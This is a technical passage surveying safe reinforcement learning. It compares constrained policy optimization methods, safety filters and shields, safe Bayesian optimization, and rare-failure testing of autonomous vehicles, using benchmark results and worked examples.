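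Achiam and colleagues usually compensated for these errors by tightening the constraint, adding to each step's cost the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 to 20 steps.

In their tests, CPO brought the average cost close to the limit and mostly kept it there. These averages cover five or ten seeds, and most of the plots show the tightened cost. Although an average close to the limit is good evidence that CPO can steer the cost toward a target, it gives little evidence that each policy stays below the limit. If the costs of different seeds scatter evenly around the limit, half of the policies exceed it.

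### Penalties that react too late

A simpler approach is to subtract a fixed penalty for unsafe steps from the reward, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. When Achiam and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to run in a circle, a penalty weight of 1 led to very high costs, and with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

*Lagrangian methods*, which cause the cost swings described in the second section, adjust the weight λ after each round:

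λ_new = max(0, λ + η(C − d))

C is the measured cost in the latest round, and η is a learning rate.

An invented example shows how large the swings can become. The limit is 25, and the cost starts there. The cost rises by 5 per round without a penalty, stays constant at λ = 1, and falls by 5 per round at λ = 2. If λ starts at zero and η is 0.01, the cost reaches 47.5 in round 7, just before λ passes 1. The cost is still above the limit, so λ keeps rising and reaches 2 by round 14, when the cost is back at 25. The cost then drops to 2.5 in round 21 before the cycle starts again. The average cost over a cycle is about 25, so weak violation is close to zero, but strong violation is 200 per cycle.

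Lagrangian methods therefore do not guarantee that the policy will meet the cost limit in each round, even when theory shows that the final policy will. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy may violate its constraints while the penalty weight is still adapting. CPO instead computes its weights from scratch at every update.

A long safe period doesn't rule out later violations. In the running task, the Lagrangian method roughly met the limit until about round 350, when the robot learned to run. The new skill required a higher penalty weight than the method had reached, so the cost spiked. A test of the first 300 rounds would have missed the spike. Starting with a very high weight of 1,000 kept a simpler robot safe in other tasks, but it could greatly reduce the reward.

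Researchers have still often preferred Lagrangian methods to CPO. Belouadah and colleagues cite the 2019 Safety Gym benchmark, a set of simulated navigation tasks, as evidence that methods with simpler updates can match or outperform algorithms like CPO. Their own 2026 results partly support this. In four navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25, a plain Lagrangian method had final costs between 22.0 and 26.8, compared with 25.0 to 33.3 for CPO. In two walking tasks, CPO had lower costs than the Lagrangian method.

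### Violations during training in recent benchmarks

Tomilin and colleagues trained four methods, with ten seeds each, on the easiest versions of their eight CRAX tasks. They measured cumulative violation, the average overshoot as a fraction of the limit. The first method is a plain Lagrangian. The second adds *PID control*, a standard engineering technique, so that the penalty also responds to the current overshoot and to how quickly the cost is changing. The third, P3O, raises a penalty coefficient when the policy violates the constraint. The fourth, FOCOPS, restricts each update in a similar way to CPO.

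| Task | Violations during training |
|---|---|
| Humanoid Velocity | All methods except FOCOPS exceeded the limit; P3O's average overshoot was more than 100% of it |
| Point Push | All four exceeded the limit noticeably, P3O the most |
| Point Circle | All four exceeded the limit noticeably; P3O was not the worst |
| Point Goal, Spider Lift, Reacher Reach | P3O had the highest cumulative violation |
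| Humanoid Height, Walker Pathway | No method exceeded the limit |

The cost limit was 25, so P3O's result on Humanoid Velocity means that its overshoot averaged more than 25 over all of training. If all the violations occurred in the first half, the average cost in that half was above 75. The final policies of all four methods still met the limit, so a table of final costs would have shown no problem.

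FOCOPS stayed within the speed limit on this task, but its humanoid barely learned to walk, so it was too slow to break the limit. Staying within the limit on Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway is also uninformative, because even an algorithm that ignored costs ended within the limit there.

PID control reduced violations compared with the plain Lagrangian in every task where either method exceeded the limit. Its design would suggest this result, because the penalty can increase before violations accumulate. But PID control doesn't guarantee safety in any particular round.

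Safety during training can also conflict with how benchmarks rank methods. In eight of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, the most of any method, P3O had the highest reward among the methods whose final policy was safe. The plain Lagrangian did so in only two, but its final policy was safe in 23, compared with 17 for P3O.

Belouadah and colleagues designed CSPO to recover from violations faster. While the cost is above the limit, CSPO adds a correction that depends on how steeply the cost responds to changes in the policy. If the response is steep, a small change is enough and a larger one would overshoot, but a flatter response requires a larger change. The correction disappears once the policy is safe, so it doesn't alter which policy is optimal.

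Each method was trained for 500 rounds with five seeds. The table shows the average number of rounds above the cost limit and, in brackets, the average time to safety in rounds.

| Task | CSPO | Plain Lagrangian | Lagrangian with PID control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 66 (3.1) | 112 (7.1) | 144 (6.5) |
| Car Button | 116 (4.5) | 214 (11.8) | 108 (12.3) |
| Ant | 123 (5.2) | 122 (14.0) | 135 (8.9) |
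| Hopper | 13 (2.3) | 83 (20.7) | 114 (9.5) |

CSPO usually returned to safety faster than the two Lagrangian methods, but it didn't always have fewer unsafe rounds. All six methods in the full comparison averaged at least 13 rounds above the limit on each of the nine tasks.

Some of these violations may be measurement noise. A round has 20,000 steps, or about 20 full-length runs. If the costs of individual runs have a standard deviation of 20, the average of 20 runs has a standard error of 4.5. A policy with a true average cost of 23 would then appear to exceed the limit of 25 in about a third of rounds.

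The recovery times suggest that some of the measured violations were real. If each measurement used only that round's runs and the true cost stayed at 23, noise would produce false violations lasting 1.5 rounds on average. The plain Lagrangian's violations lasted 7 to 21 rounds in the four tasks above.

### A method that claims safety throughout training

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024) make a stronger claim in *Embedding Safety into RL*. They describe their algorithm, Constrained Trust Region Policy Optimization (C-TRPO), as "guaranteeing constraint satisfaction throughout training".

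C-TRPO adds a barrier term to the KL divergence it uses to measure the distance between two policies. This term makes the distance go to infinity as the new policy's cost approaches the limit, so any finite step from a safe policy leads to another safe policy. In CPO, the limit has no effect on an update until the policy's cost gets close to it.

This argument holds only for the exact algorithm, which nobody can run because calculating the distance requires the new policy's true cost before that policy has been run. Milosevic and colleagues explain that the program instead estimates this cost from the old policy's runs, as CPO does. Their bound for the practical update also resembles CPO's, and its slack is no larger. They prove that learning never leaves the safe set, but only for a continuous version with exact gradients and infinitely small steps.

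The barrier still makes the program's updates more cautious. The formula used in the experiments, with a step size of 0.01, lets one update raise a policy's estimated cost by at most about 0.3 when that estimate is 5 below the limit. But this protection depends on the estimate of the current cost. If the standard error is 4.5, as in the example above, a policy that seems to be 5 below the limit may already be above it.

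When the program detects a violation, it ignores the reward and reduces the cost until it is below 80% of the limit.

Milosevic and colleagues tested C-TRPO on eight tasks with five seeds each. They report each policy's final cost and the total overshoot during training, which is the same as strong violation. The usual cost limit in this benchmark is 25.

| Task | C-TRPO's final cost | C-TRPO's total overshoot | CPO's total overshoot |
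|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah Velocity | 20.0 | 105 | 1,142 |
| Humanoid Velocity | 12.2 | 186 | 117 |
| Ant Velocity | 18.8 | 244 | 1,324 |
| Hopper Velocity | 20.4 | 1,056 | 3,568 |
| Racecar Circle | 21.7 | 1,466 | 2,247 |
| Point Goal | 29.6 | 2,460 | 2,532 |
| Point Push | 27.1 | 2,626 | 2,701 |
| Car Button | 36.8 | 6,300 | 6,067 |

C-TRPO clearly improved on CPO in three of the four velocity tasks. On Point Goal, Point Push and Car Button, the two methods were about equally unsafe. If training lasted 500 rounds, as it did in the CSPO experiments of the same length, the overshoot on Car Button averaged 12.6 per round, about half the limit.

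These totals include any violations at the start of training, but the guarantee assumes that the first policy is safe, so the final costs are stronger evidence against the claim. Under the exact algorithm, a policy that became safe would stay safe, so a policy that is above the limit at the end of training either never became safe or became unsafe again. On Point Goal and Car Button, even the lower ends of the confidence intervals are above 25.

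Belouadah and colleagues tested C-TRPO separately and found the same problem on Car Button, where its cost averaged 34.8 over the last 100 rounds. C-TRPO also exceeded the limit on Point Button (28.9) and Car Goal (28.3), but stayed below it in the other six tasks.

Milosevic and colleagues nevertheless classify C-TRPO as probably safe at the end of training, based on the *interquartile mean* over all tasks and seeds, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of results. This mean is useful for comparing typical performance, but it can leave out the results that matter most for safety. The five Car Button policies make up an eighth of the 40 training runs, so the mean could exclude all of them.

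### What it would take to test every round

The measured violations show that the C-TRPO program does not always stay within the benchmark's cost limit during training. They are consistent with the theorem, which concerns discounted cost and an update that the program only approximates. For example, a total cost of 36.8 spread evenly over 1,000 steps is a discounted cost of less than 4 when γ = 0.99.

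Results for one program may also not carry over to another program with the same name. On Humanoid Velocity, P3O had no overshoot in the tests by Milosevic and colleagues, but it exceeded the limit by more than 100% on average in CRAX. The two tasks differ in their details and in the length of training. The programs also differ, since Milosevic and colleagues describe P3O's penalty weight as fixed, whereas the CRAX version increases it after violations. A penalty that starts low gives the policy time to become unsafe, which may explain much of the difference.

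Confirming that a cost limit holds is harder than showing that it doesn't. Tomilin and colleagues found that with five seeds, the 95% confidence interval for a final score extended about 22% either side of the average. At that precision, confirming a limit of 25 would require a measured cost below about 20.5. Even then, the result would apply to the method's final policies on average, not to every policy produced during training.

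A better test would save the policy after every update and simulate fresh runs of each one. Running each of 500 policies 500 times for 1,000 steps would take 250 million steps, half as many as one CRAX training run. At the top speeds that Tomilin and colleagues measured, this would take 4 to 12 minutes on one graphics processor.

If the costs of individual runs again have a standard deviation of 20, the standard error for each policy would be about 0.9. If the tester divided a 5% chance of error among the 500 policies, measured costs below about 21.7 for every policy would confirm that all of them met the limit. This result would apply to only one training run, so the tester would have to repeat the test with many seeds to reach a conclusion about the method. An algorithm that steers toward a cost of 25 will almost never pass, so a designer who needs the limit to hold in every round should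 set a lower target.

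## Do safety filters prevent every violation while the policy learns?

The methods in the previous section limit a policy's average cost, and any update can push that average over the limit. A safety filter instead replaces individual unsafe actions. If the filter works correctly, updates to the policy don't affect safety.

Suppose a car drives toward a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 m to stop. At 9 m, it hasn't hit the wall yet but can no longer avoid it. A filter that waits until a collision is imminent therefore acts too late. To prevent the collision, a filter has to keep the car in a smaller safe set, the states from which it can still stop in time.

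The policy proposes an acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The filter calculates where the car would be 0.1 seconds later and allows the action if the car could still stop from there. If it couldn't, a *replacing* filter brakes as hard as possible, while a *projecting* filter applies the permitted action closest to the proposal. If the car is 10.6 m from the wall and the policy proposes zero acceleration, the replacing filter brakes at 5 m/s² and the projecting filter at about 2 m/s².

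### Why updates need no new proof

Every run starts in the safe set, and the filter allows only actions that keep the car there, so the car never leaves it. This argument doesn't depend on the policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves the result for any sequence of policies that any learning algorithm produces during training. The designer therefore has no δ to divide among the rounds, and the guarantee doesn't weaken with repeated updates.

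The argument does depend on the filter and the system:

- The filter's model must be accurate, or the filter needs a safety margin that covers the model's errors.
- Every state in the safe set must offer an action that keeps the system in the set. In front of a wall, a stationary car can simply stay where it is. With pedestrians this is less clear, because one of them may walk into the stationary car.
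- The filter must check often enough, or allow for what happens between checks.

Filters that learn their model from data have trouble meeting the first two conditions. *CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) trains several neural networks on recorded data and uses their estimated uncertainty as a margin around the predicted next state. Such a margin holds only with a certain probability at each step. The filter therefore no longer gives a hard guarantee, because a long run can easily contain an error that exceeds the margin, as with the pooled errors in the section on carrying guarantees over.

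When no action satisfies the safety condition, CAPSULE relaxes the condition as little as possible. The controller then always has an available action, but the state may leave the safe set. Narava and colleagues therefore describe their result as a significant reduction in violations, not their elimination.

### A filter with a learned backup policy

Finding a large safe set is easy for a car and a wall but very hard for a drone, whose state has many dimensions. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) avoids calculating the set in advance. Its method, PS2-RL, starts with a small region around a steady state, such as level flight, where a simple controller provably keeps the system safe. It then trains a *backup policy* to return to this region from as far away as possible. The backup policy's reward is βᴺ if it gets there safely in N steps, with β just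 below 1, and zero if it fails, so it learns to return quickly.

At each control step, the filter simulates the backup policy from the current state for a fixed time. It also calculates how a small change in the current action would shift the simulated path. It then projects the main policy's proposed action onto the set of actions that keep the whole path safe and its end inside the small region. These constraints are a form of the control barrier functions described earlier.

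The backup policy is a neural network, but the method requires no proofs about its behavior because the simulation shows directly whether it can bring the system to safety from the current state. As long as it can, the filter permits the backup policy's action and so always has a solution.

Yun and colleagues tested PS2-RL on two tasks in which the policy must follow a path that leaves the safe set. A unicycle-like vehicle follows a path that swings 2.5 m to each side in a lane that allows 1.8 m, and a quadcopter flies a loop that peaks at 3.5 m under a 3 m ceiling. They trained each method with ten seeds and simulated 1,000 runs per seed. SAC, a standard learning algorithm without constraints, was given a penalty for violations. The errors are typical distances from the path.

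| Method | Vehicle: safe runs | Sideways error | Quadcopter: safe runs | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| SAC, high penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| SAC, Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Control barrier function filter | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
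| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

PS2-RL had no violations in 10,000 runs of either task, and with the learned backup policy it followed the path much more closely than the other methods that had no violations. The difference between the last two rows comes from the backup policy. Near the ceiling, the learned one could rescue the quadcopter from 69% of the tested states, compared with 36% for the hand-designed one, so the filter needed to intervene less often.

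The safety figures alone are weaker evidence for the filter than they seem, because the share of safe runs hardly distinguishes a proven method from a well-chosen penalty. SAC with a high penalty, which has no safety guarantee, also completed 10,000 vehicle runs without a violation. Its worst violation on the quadcopter task was 4 mm.

Model predictive shielding has a safety proof, yet 2.2% of its vehicle runs were unsafe, with the worst violation reaching 0.67 m. Yun and colleagues note that these violations occurred with a controller that acts only at fixed intervals.

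To test more directly whether the filter protects any policy, Yun and colleagues applied it to a policy for the quadcopter that had never trained with it. All runs were safe, but the tracking error was 41–45% higher than with a policy that had trained with the filter.

### Violations during training

The table above describes finished policies, but Oh and colleagues counted violations while the policy was learning, in two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark. A simulated car has to reach a goal among pillars or drive fast around a circle, without touching the surrounding wall.

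The two filters compared both rely on a learned fallback policy. The *rollout-based* filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and allows the action only if the simulated car stops safely. It had no violations with any of five seeds during 100,000 training steps in the goal task and 150,000 in the circle task. The *value-based* filter uses a neural network to predict whether the current state is safe. It allowed some violations because the network is only approximately correct, but fewer than CPO or SAC without a filter.

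Oh and colleagues prove that a safety filter need not hold back learning, as designers often worry it will. Their theorem assumes a *perfect* filter, one that changes an action only if the action would take the system out of the largest possible safe set. The best safe policy never proposes such an action, so the filter never changes what it does. A filtered policy also acts safely, so it can't do better than the best safe policy. A policy that is optimal behind the filter is therefore as good as the best safe policy.

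In the experiments, policies trained behind either filter earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. In the circle task, the policy trained behind the rollout-based filter learned faster and ended with a higher reward, probably because the filter kept the car from wasting time on crashes. Real filters are more cautious than the theorem assumes, and the difference between the two versions of PS2-RL shows how much this caution can reduce performance.

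### A shield that doesn't know the constraints

Some designers have a simulator but no formula for what is unsafe. Pflueger and Everett (2025), in *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*, allow an action only if their planner finds a way back from the resulting state to the previous one. Finding a way back shows that the resulting state is safe, provided that unsafe states are impossible to leave.

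They compared this shield with an *oracle*, a shield given the exact set of unsafe states. They trained each method with ten seeds on two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving around a sinkhole. PPO is the standard unconstrained algorithm from the first section.

| | Pole: runs with a violation | Pole: reward | Sinkhole: runs with a violation | Sinkhole: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no shield | 77.3% | 542 | 4.6% | 959 |
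| PPO with oracle | 0% | 538 | 0% | 782 |
| PPO with reversibility shield | 0% | 534 | 0% | 843 |

Two earlier methods that learn during training which actions are reversible still had violations in 4% to 59% of runs.

In another test, a robot acted at random among 15 obstacles, and the shield classified up to three million actions as safe or unsafe. Its classification differed from the oracle's 264,064 times with a strict tolerance for what counts as returning, and 27,974 times with a looser one. In every such case the shield had rejected a safe action, so it never approved an unsafe one. Pflueger and Everett don't report how many of the actions were unsafe, so it's unclear how strong this evidence is.

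The assumption about unsafe states is also easier to satisfy here than in most applications, because both training simulators end a run at the first violation, which makes violations irreversible by design. In other applications, a violation may be reversible. For example, a car that exceeds a speed limit can slow down again, so this shield would not treat the speeding as unsafe.

When the shield can't find an acceptable action after several attempts, it aborts the run and resets the simulator. An aborted run doesn't count as a violation, and neither do the runs without a solution in the second section. The aborts may also explain why even the oracle lowered the reward in the sinkhole task. That result seems to contradict the theorem of Oh and colleagues, but their filter substitutes a safe action and lets the run continue.

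### What happens without the filter

When Yun and colleagues removed the safety filter from a quadcopter policy that had been trained with it, the share of safe runs fell from 100% to zero. The policy had learned to steer toward the loop above the ceiling and relied on the filter to keep it safe.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, explain why policies learn to propose unsafe actions. Suppose the highest safe acceleration is 1. A projecting filter changes proposals of 2 and 5 to 1, so all three proposals earn the same reward, and the reward doesn't steer the policy toward the safe one. They call this *action aliasing*.

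They compare two ways to train with a projecting filter. The designer can treat the filter as part of the environment, so the learner sees only the results of its proposals, or as part of the policy, so the learning algorithm takes the filter's calculation into account. The filter is active in both cases, so the choice affects learning but not safety.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy. The individual updates are also identical for a common type of algorithm that learns stochastic policies and estimates only the value of states. For deterministic policies, aliasing, in which the filter maps different proposed actions to the same safe action, harms learning more when the filter is part of the policy. A small change to the proposed action in the direction of the filter's correction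 doesn't change the result, so the algorithm gets no signal to improve the proposal in that direction. Some of these training runs failed to converge, and training took 3 to 12 times as long.

A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed action and the executed one. The table shows the penalty's effect on how often the filter intervened per run, for deterministic policies with the filter as part of the environment. Reward is negative in all these tasks, so values closer to zero are better.

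| Task | Interventions, no penalty | Interventions, with penalty | Reward, no penalty | Reward, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a quadcopter | 194 | 46 | −49 | −43 |
| Managing a building's energy | 17 | 0 | −16 | −21 |
| Navigating around obstacles | 84 | 97 | −34 | −48 |

The quadcopter's runs appear to last 200 steps, which would mean that the filter corrected almost every action when there was no penalty. With the largest of the four penalties, the policy needed fewer corrections and performed better. In the navigation task, where the shortest path runs close to obstacles, the same penalty led to more corrections and worse performance.

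Markgraf and colleagues reported zero interventions in the energy task, but they didn't test whether the filter could be switched off, and their figure comes from only seven trained policies. Even if none of the seven ever needed the filter, up to 35% of policies trained this way could still need it, at 95% confidence. The next update may also change what the policy proposes. A test should therefore run the policy and filter together, exactly as they will operate, and record the interventions. If the filter has to correct the policy at nearly every step, safety depends on how accurate the filter's model is.

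### Safe tuning with guessed constants

*SafeOpt*, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, tunes a controller that has a few settings, such as how strongly a drone reacts to a position error. It doesn't need a model of the system's motion. In each round it tries one combination of settings and measures the performance, and it must never try a combination whose true performance is below a threshold h.

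SafeOpt starts from at least one setting that the designer knows to be safe. It fits a *Gaussian process* to the results so far, a statistical model that gives each untried setting a predicted performance μ and a standard deviation σ. The cautious estimate of a setting's performance is

μ − βσ

SafeOpt uses this estimate and a limit on how fast performance can change between settings to determine which settings are safe. Of the safe settings that could be the best or could enlarge the safe region, it tests the one whose performance is most uncertain.

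With probability at least 1−δ, SafeOpt tries no unsafe setting in any round, so the designer doesn't have to add up the chance of a violation from each round. That is an unusually strong guarantee for a method that learns from data. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the proof to several constraints at once.

The guarantee requires a sufficiently large β:

β = B + a term for measurement noise

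B is an upper bound on the performance function's *norm*, a measure of how high its peaks are and how quickly it varies. The designer must know B before the first trial, even though the function is unknown. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found no practical way to derive B from what engineers usually know about a system. To their knowledge, every earlier implementation had instead used a rule of thumb, such as β = 2, 3 or 4, which voids the guarantee.

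They measured the consequences on 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10. For each function, they repeated the whole tuning process 10,000 times, with 20 trials each time and δ = 0.01. The last row shows their own algorithm, LoSBO.

| Version | Unsafe, average function | Unsafe, worst function | Never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.9% | 88.8% |
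| B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.2% | 88.8% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.4% | 82.5% |
| B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.3% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.9% |

"Unsafe" is the share of tuning processes with at least one unsafe trial. The theorem requires β to be above 10 when the norm is 10, so the popular choice of β = 2 gives an uncertainty range less than a fifth as wide as required.

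For B = 2.5, the average failure rate was below the permitted 1%, but the rate for the worst function was 13 times that limit. The guarantee applies to each function separately, and a designer has only one system to tune, so a tester who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that this version passes.

Choosing a very large B to be safe doesn't work either, because the uncertainty range becomes so wide that SafeOpt can't certify any new setting. With B = 20, it failed to start in two thirds of cases.

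Safety also depends on the *length scale*, another constant the designer chooses, which is the distance over which settings have similar performance. When Fiedler and colleagues set it to four times the true value, they reported violations in 12.57% of all tuning processes. They also reported a rate of 9.43% for the worst function. These figures can't both be right, because an average can't exceed the maximum. The experiment therefore shows that a wrong length scale can cause violations, but not how often.

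### Replacing the guess

LoSBO separates safety from the Gaussian process. It needs a limit L on how much performance can change per unit of distance between settings, and a limit E on the measurement noise. After measuring a performance of y, it allows any setting for which

y − E − L × distance ≥ h

If y = 16, E = 1, L = 5 and h = 10, the search can move up to one unit away. The Gaussian process only suggests where to search within the safe region, so a bad value of β can slow the search but not make it unsafe. If L and E are correct, no unsafe trial can occur.

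LoSBO's zero in the table is less impressive than it looks, because Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true functions and added 10%. They tested LoSBO only with a correct constant, although they tested SafeOpt with wrong ones. In the example above, if performance can actually change by 8 per unit, a setting one unit away may have a performance of only 7, well below the threshold. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review, notes that finding a valid L isn't trivial in practice.

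L at least has a clear physical meaning. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. In a simulator, the designer can freely try unsafe settings and look for the steepest change, but the result is only as accurate as the simulator.

Other papers estimate the norm from data. *PACSBO* (2024) does this while tuning. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability. Such a proof always needs a further assumption, because a finite number of trials can't rule out a sudden drop in performance just beyond the settings already tried.

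Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, deal with the noise term instead. Their bounds also cover noise that occasionally produces extreme values, and they used these bounds to tune a simulated robot arm. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) replaces the norm bound with another measure of uncertainty. Its method tuned a real pendulum on a rotating arm without a violation. This is encouraging, but a test on one system is little evidence about the worst case.

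### Breaking one assumption at a time

A simulation can't reveal an error in the filter's model if the filter and the simulator use the same equations. The filters of Yun and colleagues, Oh and colleagues, and Pflueger and Everett all make predictions using the simulated system's dynamics. Their results are good evidence that the programs work when the assumptions hold. A tester can find out what happens when the assumptions fail by changing the simulator but not the filter.

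The example of the car and the wall shows how such a test works. The policy always commands a speed of 10 m/s. The replacing filter checks every 0.1 seconds and, once it intervenes, brakes until the car stops. The car starts at a random distance from the wall, so it begins to brake between 10 and 11 m away and has up to 1 m to spare.

| Change to the simulation | Runs that hit the wall |
|---|---|
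| None | 0% |
| Brakes 2% weaker than in the model | 20% |
| Brakes 4% weaker | 42% |
| Brakes respond 0.05 seconds late | 50% |
| Measured distance has a random error (standard deviation 0.2 m) | 8% |
| Filter checks every 0.2 seconds but still calculates with 0.1 | 50% |

These errors are small by engineering standards, but each turns a perfect safety record into a bad one. A projecting filter would do even worse with weak brakes, because it uses up the spare distance the first time it intervenes. The car would then hit the wall in almost every run, though at low speed.

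Testers should use a policy that makes the filter intervene as much as possible, not just the latest trained one. A cautious policy that starts to brake 15 m from the wall stops in time even if the brakes are 30% weaker than in the model, so it would pass every test in the table without the filter intervening. If the next update makes the policy bolder, the same filter fails. The guarantee covers every policy only while its assumptions hold, and once one of them is wrong, safety depends on the policy again.

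Increasing each error until the first violation appears is also more informative than testing a single value. With a margin of 0.5 m, the filter tolerates brakes up to 4.8% weaker than in the model, or a delay of up to 0.05 seconds. A designer can compare these limits with measurements of the real brakes.

Testing one assumption at a time shows which one caused a failure, but real systems often violate several at once. With the 0.5 m margin, the car never hits the wall if the brakes are either 4% weaker or respond 0.05 seconds late, but it hits the wall in 42% of runs if both happen together.

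## What failures can a simulation test miss?

The weak brakes and late responses in the previous section made collisions common, so a few runs were enough to find them. Many dangerous situations are much rarer. Suppose a pedestrian steps out suddenly in one run out of 1,000, and the car comes too close in 20% of those runs. The overall failure rate is then 0.02%, so a test with 2,000 random runs has a 67% chance of finding no failures.

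According to a rule of thumb in *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026), estimating a failure rate θ to within 10%, at 95% confidence, takes about 400/θ random runs. For the pedestrian, that is two million runs. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, treat the rarity of such events as a central obstacle to making driverless cars safe.

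### Searching for failures

In guided search, the tester starts with an ordinary run, changes the pedestrian's movements slightly, and keeps the changes that reduce the smallest gap to the car. If the gap shrinks from 1.4 to 1.1 and then to 0.7, the search has found a violation of the 0.8 limit. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* notes that this kind of search, called *falsification*, is easier than proving safety and needs fewer assumptions about the system.

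*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests the planning software of a commercial driverless truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The paper compares random noise with two search methods. *Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary to cause a collision with noise that is as likely as possible. *Diffusion-based failure sampling* generates many noise patterns, keeps the most dangerous 30%, trains a generative model on them and repeats.

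| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | none | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 1,000 | 300 | 3.1% |

The method that finds the most collisions may not be the most useful. Adaptive stress testing tended to find the same kind of failure repeatedly, so a developer who fixed that failure would have learned little about the others. The noise it used was also far less likely than the noise found by the diffusion method.

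The diffusion method's nine collisions were more varied. Warner and colleagues classify four as unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than it can, and five as planner failures. But a collision that is unavoidable at one moment may have been avoidable earlier, as with the car 9 m from the wall, so the planner may have contributed to the four "unavoidable" collisions too.

These collisions disprove the claim that the truck never collides under this noise model. Because the search chose the noise, they can't show how often the truck collides. The 2,000 random runs without a collision still put that rate below 0.15% at 95% confidence.

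A search that finds no failures is even harder to interpret. It may have stopped at a scenario where every small change widens the gap between the car and the pedestrian, while a very different scenario leads to a collision. For example, if the car can pass in front of the pedestrian or behind, a search that starts with one case may never try the other. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* points out that common search methods usually find only some of the possible failures. The zero-failure calculation doesn't apply to such a search, because it requires runs drawn at random from the conditions the guarantee covers.

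### Making failures common and correcting for it

In *importance sampling*, the tester also concentrates on dangerous scenarios, but records how much more often they occur in the test than in normal operation. The arithmetic is the same as for weighting old runs, except that the tester changes the scenarios instead of the policy.

Suppose the tester makes the pedestrian step out suddenly in half of 1,000 runs.

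| Pedestrian | Normal share | Share in the test | Weight | Runs | Violations | Weighted violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps out suddenly | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 500 | 100 | 0.2 |
| Walks as usual | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated failure rate is 0.2/1,000, or 0.02%, which is correct. Reaching a precision of 10% takes about 3,500 runs instead of two million.

The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the car also fails in one out of 1,000 ordinary runs because low sun blinds its camera, which makes the true failure rate about 0.12%. There is a 61% chance that none of the 500 ordinary runs contains such a failure, in which case the estimate will be around 0.02%, six times too low. As with the manoeuvres that the old policy rarely tried, the estimate is correct only on average.

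Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, applied the idea to simulated traffic. They trained the surrounding vehicles to make occasional hostile manoeuvres at the moments when these matter most. They said ordinary random testing would take hundreds of millions of miles, and their method greatly reduced that number without biasing the estimate.

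Trials with uneven weights can also provide very little information. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used weighted trials to test a real robot arm that picks up a banana. After an update, the estimated failure rate fell from 11.2% to 3.7%. The estimate came from 50 trials, but their weights were so uneven that they provided only about as much information as 12 unweighted trials. At a failure rate of 3.7%, 12 trials would produce less than half a failure on average, so the true rate remains very uncertain.

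### The safety paradox

Successful updates make the remaining failures harder to find. In a simulated walking task, He and colleagues reduced a robot's failure rate from 3.58 to 1.47 per 10,000. By the rule above, estimating the rate to within 10% takes about 1.1 million random runs before the updates and about 2.7 million after them.

Rare violations are a problem for the learner as well as the tester. Many safe learning algorithms estimate how likely each state is to lead to a violation, and they learn this from violations in their own data. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a *safety paradox*, arguing that a safer policy produces fewer violations to learn from, so its estimate of which states are safe gets worse and the next updates may make it less safe again.

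If the true risk of a violation from a particular state is 10% and the learner estimates it from 100 runs, the standard error is about 30% of the true value. If an update reduces the risk to 0.1%, there is a 90% chance that none of the 100 runs contains a violation. The estimated risk is then zero, and nothing discourages the policy from taking more risks in that state.

The estimate's standard error has fallen from 3 percentage points to 0.3, so the estimate has improved in absolute terms. The paradox is about relative error, which matters when the goal is zero violations.

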